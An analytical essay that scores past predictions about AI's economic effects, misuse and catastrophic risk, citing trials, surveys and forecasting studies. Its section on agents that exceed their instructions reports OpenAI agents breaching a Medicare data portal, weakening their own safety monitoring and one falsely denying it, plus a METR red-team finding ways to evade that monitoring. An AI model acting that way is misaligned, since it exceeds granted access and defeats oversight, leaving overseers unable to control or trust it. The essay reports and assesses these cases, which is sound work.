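Building data centers raises GDP whether or not the finished centers are useful. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that construction and equipment have raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Spending above the earlier trend reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which doesn't count toward US output. Rising share prices have also made households richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6%. Neither figure includes any gain from people using AI at work, and Furman calls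 the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". So the 0.6% can't be used to support Goldman's forecast, which was about work becoming more productive.

### Fast sales and shallow use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will spread the way electricity and the internet did, not that it is unimportant. Researchers can improve AI methods quickly, but companies then have to build useful products, and people and organizations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this last step to take decades, with the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous.

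Revenue is weaker evidence against them than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion of annualized revenue by July 2026, faster than almost all the forecasters in the surveys expected. But even if every customer were American, that would equal only 0.3% of US GDP, which is about $34 trillion based on Furman's figures (he puts US spending on data centers and their equipment at $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP).

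Anyone grading a revenue forecast also has to check which accounting method the forecaster had in mind, since the choice can change the figure by 40%. Axios, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), explains that the widely quoted $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Fortune (December 2026) put OpenAI's figure at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months.

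Surveys of businesses fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, conducted around the end of 2025, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. A company counts as a user even if it uses AI very little, so this figure is weak evidence of rapid diffusion. Carollo and colleagues find that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that executives perceived larger productivity gains than were measured.

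Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI, but the extra hours have so far produced nothing, which lowers their productivity. Most haven't made serious use of it. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. This would explain how revenue can grow so quickly while national productivity hardly changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right so far about the depth of adoption, and heavy spending by a minority of customers doesn't refute them. But adoption would also look shallow at first if AI were spreading quickly. By the measure Todd used, AI helped with 5.7% of work at the end of 2025. If that share doubled every year, it would pass 45% by the end of 2028, and their prediction that adoption will take decades would look badly wrong. A share still below 15% by then would strongly support their argument.

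### Do programmers work faster?

Programmers were early and heavy users of AI, so forecasts about productivity should come true for them first. Critics' best evidence came from METR's randomized trial of programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial included 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards.

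The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the draw, they couldn't make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

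| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists, before the results | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts, before the results | −38% | 62 minutes |
| The developers, before starting | −24% | 76 minutes |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

Every group's average forecast was that AI would speed the developers up, but the trial found that it slowed them down. The developers still believed afterward that AI had saved them time, which is a good reason to distrust testimonials from either side. But the trial was small, and its margin of error ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other kinds of work or to later models. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence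 for five.

The slowdown probably didn't last. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits finished about 4% faster. Both margins of error included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

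That kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial will find no saving. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

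In November METR tried a design in which nobody had to give up AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures how much better one model is than the other on a single task, not how much either helps compared with having no AI.

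The experts' forecast of a 39% time saving was wrong for early 2025, but it may describe some programmers reasonably well by now. Critics who cite the first trial as if it measured today's tools are underestimating how much time those tools save.

### More code, but not much more software

Two studies from 2026 looked at what programmers produce instead of how long they take. One of them, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the company didn't later undo a larger share of them.

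An order like that invites people to split their work into smaller pieces, so He and colleagues checked for this and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Output hardly jumped when the order came. It rose when each developer started using AI, and took about nine months to double. Developers also worked more, with active days rising from 14.1 to 15.2 a month and off-hours activity from 7% to 11%. If total output doubled, output per active day still rose to about 1.86 times its earlier level.

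*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found that AI tools raised coding activity much more than software releases. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan, summarizing the study, reports only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The study also found a moderate rise in new apps across four app stores, but no rise in total usage.

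Most of the gain from faster coding can disappear because coding is only part of the work on a release. Suppose a release takes ten weeks, four for coding and six for design, review and testing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, coding takes 1.4 weeks and the whole release takes 7.4. The team can then make about 35% more releases, close to what the study found. Even if coding took no time, the other six weeks would limit the increase to 67%.

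*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a bottleneck in code review in data from 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The gains in coding didn't fully carry through to software output or employment. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code could therefore come true everywhere while the supply of useful software grew far more slowly. The bottleneck may ease if AI also learns to review code reliably, so these studies don't establish a permanent limit.

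### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, predicting that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines, late 2021 and late 2026, have passed.

Hinton's advice was wrong, and the shortage of radiologists would be much worse if medical schools had followed it. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, and the share of unfilled jobs was at a record high. Mihov told Yicai that hospitals want more radiologists than before because AI lets them handle far more images.

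His claim about ability has fared better, at least for some images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results of a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms than the pair did. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

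But the trial compared a radiologist using AI with two radiologists and didn't test AI alone, so it can't show that AI "does better than radiologists" in Hinton's sense. Mammography is also only one part of a radiologist's job, which includes reading other scans and talking to other doctors. It seems fair to grade Hinton's prediction as wrong about employment and partly right about AI's ability, which came later than he predicted.

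Interim results from the same trial showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer (January 2026). This makes it possible to work out what would have to happen for jobs to disappear. The number of workers an employer needs is roughly

work demanded × time each piece of work takes ÷ hours per worker

If reading time falls by 44%, hospitals need fewer readers unless the number of scans rises by at least 79% (1 ÷ 0.56 is about 1.79). Doctors order more scans when they are cheaper and faster, and an aging population needs more anyway. Where demand can't grow much, as in a screening program that already invites every eligible woman, the same technology would reduce the number of readers. A forecaster may therefore be right about what AI can do but wrong about jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

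### Amodei's warning about office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He hedged the warning with "could", and it remains unresolved because the five-year period ends in May 2030.

The warning's predictions about entry-level office jobs and overall unemployment should be judged separately. If those jobs make up a tenth of all employment, losing half of them would add about five percentage points to the unemployment rate, assuming nobody who lost one found other work. That might just bring the rate to 10% from today's level, but reaching 20% would require heavy losses in other jobs too. There is no sign yet of either the entry-level losses or the high unemployment. Furman describes the US economy as being at what the Federal Reserve considers full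 employment.

Studies of young workers give him some support. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a gap between groups, not the share of jobs lost. For example, the gap would be 19% if employment in exposed jobs fell 10% while the comparison group's grew 11%.

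The Banque de France (October 2026) found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount hadn't discernibly fallen. Both can happen if fewer employees leave or if companies rely more on temporary contracts. A graduate looking for a first permanent job would notice the change long before it appeared in national employment figures.

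The Canadian evidence supports Amodei even less. Head Topics, in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown. The American and French comparisons partly account for such a slowdown by using other workers as a control. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and this may have hurt AI-exposed industries such as software more than others.

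Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the gap took almost four years to reach 19%. At that pace it would reach 50% in about 2032, two years after the end of the period Amodei forecast, and only in the most exposed jobs. He expects the pace to increase as AI improves, and these studies don't rule that out. So far, he seems to have correctly predicted which workers would be affected first but overestimated how many would be.

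Layoff announcements are poor evidence for his forecast. Mihov thinks companies that blame AI for job cuts are mostly using it as an excuse, having hired too many people during and after the pandemic. An executive whose company had announced such cuts told him it was "right-sizing". Employers could also cut jobs because they expect AI to replace the workers, then find that it can't. A forecast of job losses would then come true even though the forecaster had overestimated the technology.

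### What share prices can't settle

Share prices mostly reflect what investors expect particular companies to earn, which can differ from how much AI benefits customers or the economy. If competition forces AI companies to sell at cost, their customers could benefit enormously while shareholders lose most of their money. A product that adds little to national productivity could also make a company a fortune by taking customers from a rival. Critics such as Ed Zitron nevertheless often treat a coming market crash as the test of whether AI works, and enthusiasts point to rising valuations.

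Share prices can move sharply without any news about how useful AI is. On July 23, 2026, seven large US technology companies lost about $800 billion in value, according to Yicai, though no new evidence had emerged that day that AI was less capable. Alphabet and Tesla had reported strong revenue growth, but both were spending more cash than they brought in.

A crash would still slow the US economy. Using a model, Furman estimates that the end of the data center boom and the loss of the AI stock gains would together take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year and a quarter point the year after. He stresses that this is only one model. In the GDP figures, the slowdown would look like a failure of AI even if people kept using it as before.

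Predictions about the internet offer a precedent. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that it would be clear by 2005 that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Smith points out that the US was already well into a productivity boom driven by information technology. But the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, so anyone judging the prediction by share prices at that point would have thought Krugman was right.

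## Predictions about misuse, accidents and catastrophe

Governments publish productivity and employment figures every few months, but nobody keeps a comparable count of the harm AI does. Some warnings about harm are still fairly easy to judge, such as OpenAI's 2019 fears about GPT-2, while forecasts of human extinction are almost impossible to judge.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI feared that malicious users might automate deepfakes (realistic fake media). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes OpenAI's plan to release one version at a time and study the risks and benefits before releasing the next. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, records that the medium version came out in May, the large one in August and the full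 one in November.

Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had also released a language model in stages. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them. His defense doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so the model's later record can't refute it.

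When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further on extremist writing and getting it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release it.

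Misuse would have been hard to spot, though. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in 100 came from GPT-2, it would correctly flag 95 of every 10,000 posts and wrongly flag 495. Only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 probably explains little of the apparent lack of misuse. CSET notes that several researchers fully or partly reproduced the model during 2019, and that one announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. Etzioni therefore seems to have been right about this model.

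OpenAI did better when it predicted in August 2019 that the issues with large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". The prediction was vague but right about the direction. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

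### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The most prominent warnings about fake media concerned 2024, when unusually many countries held elections. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. That January, New Hampshire voters got phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary.

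In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly, examined cases from around the world that *Wired* magazine had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI and concluded that it would have been cheap.

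Their collection leaves out any fake that nobody recognized, and counting fakes doesn't measure how many votes they changed. Kokotajlo makes a similar point in defense of his failed propaganda forecast. Still, enough deepfakes to decide elections should have left more evidence than this. The forecast of a crisis in 2024 looks wrong, although the World Economic Forum's ranking can't be scored because it never defined "severe".

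### How persuasive chatbots are

Experiments measure persuasion much better than election results do. Before the 2024 US election, researchers had voters talk for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. Smithsonian magazine reports that a pro-Harris bot moved Trump supporters almost four points toward her, while a pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters more than two points toward him. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

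Hackenburg and colleagues ran a harder test, in which people in Britain rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

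| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The result is less mysterious than fears of superhuman manipulation suggest, but still concerning, because people who want to persuade voters have no reason to slow their AI down. LSE describes a related study in which arguments packed with factual claims were the most persuasive but also tended to be less accurate.

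AI has changed people's behavior as well as their opinions. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part in a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested covert influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their eight-week experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

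A campaign's main difficulty may therefore be getting voters to talk to its chatbot. If 5% of voters did, and 4% of those switched candidates, 0.2% of all voters would switch. That would change the gap between two candidates by 0.4 points, which could decide only a very close election. People who warned that AI would become highly persuasive were right, but nobody has yet shown that AI persuasion decided an election.

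### "Stochastic Parrots"

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) worried more about ordinary use than about deliberate attacks. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability without meaning anything. They warned that ever larger models would use a lot of energy and repeat the prejudices in their training text. They also expected readers to trust the models' fluent writing too much.

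Each of these harms has occurred. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimated that data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their consumption would more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared how models responded to texts in African American English and standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often in hypothetical trials. As for misplaced trust, a New York judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for submitting a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented.

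This is one of the better records among the critics, but the predictions weren't very difficult. Language models were already repeating prejudices in 2021, and their energy use was already rising. On Arb Research's difficulty scale from 1 to 5, most of these predictions would probably get a 1 or a 2. The predictions also included no quantities, so the energy warning would have come true even at a tenth of today's consumption.

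The paper's view of research priorities has held up less well. Bender, Gebru and colleagues worried that the race to build larger models was drawing effort away from other approaches to language understanding. Whether today's models "understand" anything still depends on how the word is defined, as with Bender's octopus, but AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so it's hard to argue that the effort led nowhere.

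### Biology

Forecasters have estimated the risk that AI could help someone cause an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had acquired particular abilities.

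The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems from laboratory work. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A later study found the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran an eight-week trial of how well 153 novices could carry out laboratory tasks, randomly giving some access to the internet alone and others access to AI models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three main tasks.

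| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second. With numbers that small, the true success rate with AI could have been from about 1% to 13%. The forecast of 27% was clearly too high, but the trial couldn't rule out a modest benefit from AI.

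Superforecasters came closest to predicting both success rates. But they expected AI to double the novices' chances of success, while the virologists expected it to raise them by only a third. The virologists therefore forecast AI's relative effect more accurately, even though they greatly overestimated the novices' chances.

Together, the two studies suggest that a high score on a written test doesn't mean a model can help a beginner in a laboratory. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. OpenAI has since raised its official rating for this kind of danger, which AI Digest's respondents had given a 30% chance of happening. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the standard for giving non-experts meaningful help. Forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

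The studies also raise doubts about conditional forecasts. The experts in the first study said that a result like o3's would raise the risk to 1.5%. Yet the forecasters in the second, who answered months after o3 reached that level, gave a median of 0.3%, and the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results gave 0.2%. The two groups were different people, and the second may not have known about o3. But the second study defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, which should have made its estimates higher, if anything. People may be bad at predicting how much news will change their minds.

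What happens in 2028 will hardly help to decide between the estimates. If there is no such epidemic, the person who said 0.3% will have given that outcome a 99.7% chance, and the person who said 1.5% will have given it 98.5%. An undecided reader should then become only slightly more confident in the lower figure, going from 50% to about 50.3%.

The experts thought precautions would help. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered that to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

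### Software flaws

Much better data supports the warnings that AI would find software flaws faster than people could fix them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

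Critics of the warnings can point to that stable share, but the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers use, compared with fewer than 700 among the fewer than 50,000 recorded in 2025. Attackers also may not have had time to use the most recent flaws. These figures don't measure damage, however, and one flaw in a hospital's systems could do more harm than 100 in programs that few people use.

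Fixing flaws does seem to be the bottleneck. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) cites a critical review by VulnCheck of the flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the people who maintain the software, so maintainers had fixed about 4%. Microsoft has fixed flaws much faster, with over 1,400 fixed in October alone, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026).

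The warnings were right about the number of flaws and the backlog. It is still unclear whether AI has made computer systems less safe overall, because attackers can no longer use flaws that defenders find and fix first.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Risk advocates have long predicted that capable AI systems would deceive people, exceed their instructions and weaken human oversight. Their main argument, called instrumental convergence, is that continuing to run, gaining resources and preventing interference usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, so the system may try to do these things without being asked.

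By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government wasn't told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

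Four days after that count, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation but thought this could be "benign" over-persistence (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). On that view, an agent that has learned to finish tasks treats monitoring as an obstacle.

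The incidents support the risk advocates' three predictions to different degrees. Agents have clearly exceeded their instructions. They have also weakened oversight, though apparently because they misread what they were allowed to do. The evidence of deception is the weakest, because language models often make false statements. To show that the denial was deception, investigators would need evidence that the agent had an accurate record of its actions and still gave a false account.

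Over-persistence also overlaps with instrumental convergence more than it seems to. An agent that removes safeguards because they get in the way of an ordinary task is doing roughly what the theory predicts, since the theory doesn't require malice or a wish to survive for its own sake. A useful experiment would give agents the same chance to disable monitoring when it isn't slowing them down. Over-persistence would be the better explanation if they left the monitoring alone, but OpenAI would have a more serious problem if they still disabled it.

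Nineteen cases don't show how common such behavior is, because OpenAI hasn't said how many agent runs they came from. The count is probably too low. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and found that the company wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) when the test began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

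Critics such as Marcus also deserve some credit, since he predicted that agents would be unreliable, and an unreliable agent will sometimes misread its instructions. The incidents are the strongest evidence against the expectation that agents would do only what they were told. They are much weaker evidence that AI will permanently escape human control, which would require systems that people can't detect or stop.

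### Why nobody can score extinction forecasts yet

The best evidence on how people disagree about extinction comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues that followed the 2022 tournament. It brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in 2023. Over that time, the median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

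In these forecasts, a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and a collapse would take a million years to confirm. Anyone who checks before 2100 will therefore find either that no catastrophe has happened or that it's too early to tell whether a collapse qualifies. The skeptics can look right at that point, but nobody can show that the concerned group was right.

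Survival so far is very weak evidence for the skeptics. If a 20% risk were spread evenly from mid-2023 to 2100, the chance of surviving to December 2026 would be 99.0%, compared with 99.995% on the skeptics' figure. Surviving to that date should raise an undecided reader's confidence in the skeptics' view from 50% to about 50.3%. Even survival until 2100 would raise it to only about 56%, because the concerned group also thinks survival is likely.

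Humanity's survival so far is a slightly better test of extreme forecasts. Someone who was 99% sure of catastrophe by 2100, again with the risk spread evenly, would have given humanity an 81% chance of surviving this long. But most people who worry about AI expect the danger to increase as the systems improve, so the early years test their forecasts even less. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045.

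The table lists some of the events by 2030 that participants considered as better tests. The concerned group's median comes first in each pair. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on a few.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it does | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild | 25%; 1% | 25%; 1% | No known finding |
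| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5%; 0.25% | 17%; 1.3% | No |
| AI decides or heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | 2%; 0.3% | 20%; 1% | No known case |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30%; 5% | 30%; 0.2% | Arguable |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%; 3% | 6%; 0.1% | Open |
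| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI's goals safe | 5%; 5% | 2%; 0.1% | No |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10%; 20% | 20%; 0.12% | Yes |

Only one of the events has clearly happened, and it was among the least informative. The Riemann hypothesis was on the list of problems, and the skeptics gave AI twice the chance of solving one that the concerned group did. They therefore have the better logarithmic score, −1.6 against −2.3. But the proof should barely change the skeptics' estimate of the risk, and the concerned group had said it would be slightly less worried afterward. People may have given that odd answer because they spent so little time on the question.

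The question about disabling an AI system is harder to judge. OpenAI's incidents seem to fit its list of power-seeking behavior, which includes hacking and getting around developers' attempts to restrict the system. But for the answer to be yes, the developers must also try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million, and stopping one agent's work probably isn't the same as disabling the model behind it. Even if that counts, the median skeptic would move only from 0.12% to 0.2%, while the concerned group would move to 30%, so the two sides would end up further apart.

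Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a person who thinks AI is dangerous will imagine an alarming case, while a skeptic will imagine one that only technically meets the definition. People disagreed in the same way about an actual event when they argued over whether OpenAI's agents were merely persistent.

The METR question was the best one for bringing the groups together, mainly because the concerned group would lower its estimate from 25% to about 23% if the answer was no, while the skeptics would hardly move. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Each group also said it would learn a lot if people it already trusted changed their minds. Skeptics were most interested in whether superforecasters would raise their estimates,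 and the concerned group in whether safety researchers would lower theirs.

Asking only about extinction makes the groups look further apart than they are. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group).

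Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, about 400 years after the concerned group's. One skeptic, identified as James, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question covered later centuries. He thought AGI would take longer than experts expected, and that a dangerous system would then take a long time to go wrong and kill everyone. If AGI arrives much sooner than he expected, the first part of his argument fails even if no disaster has happened.
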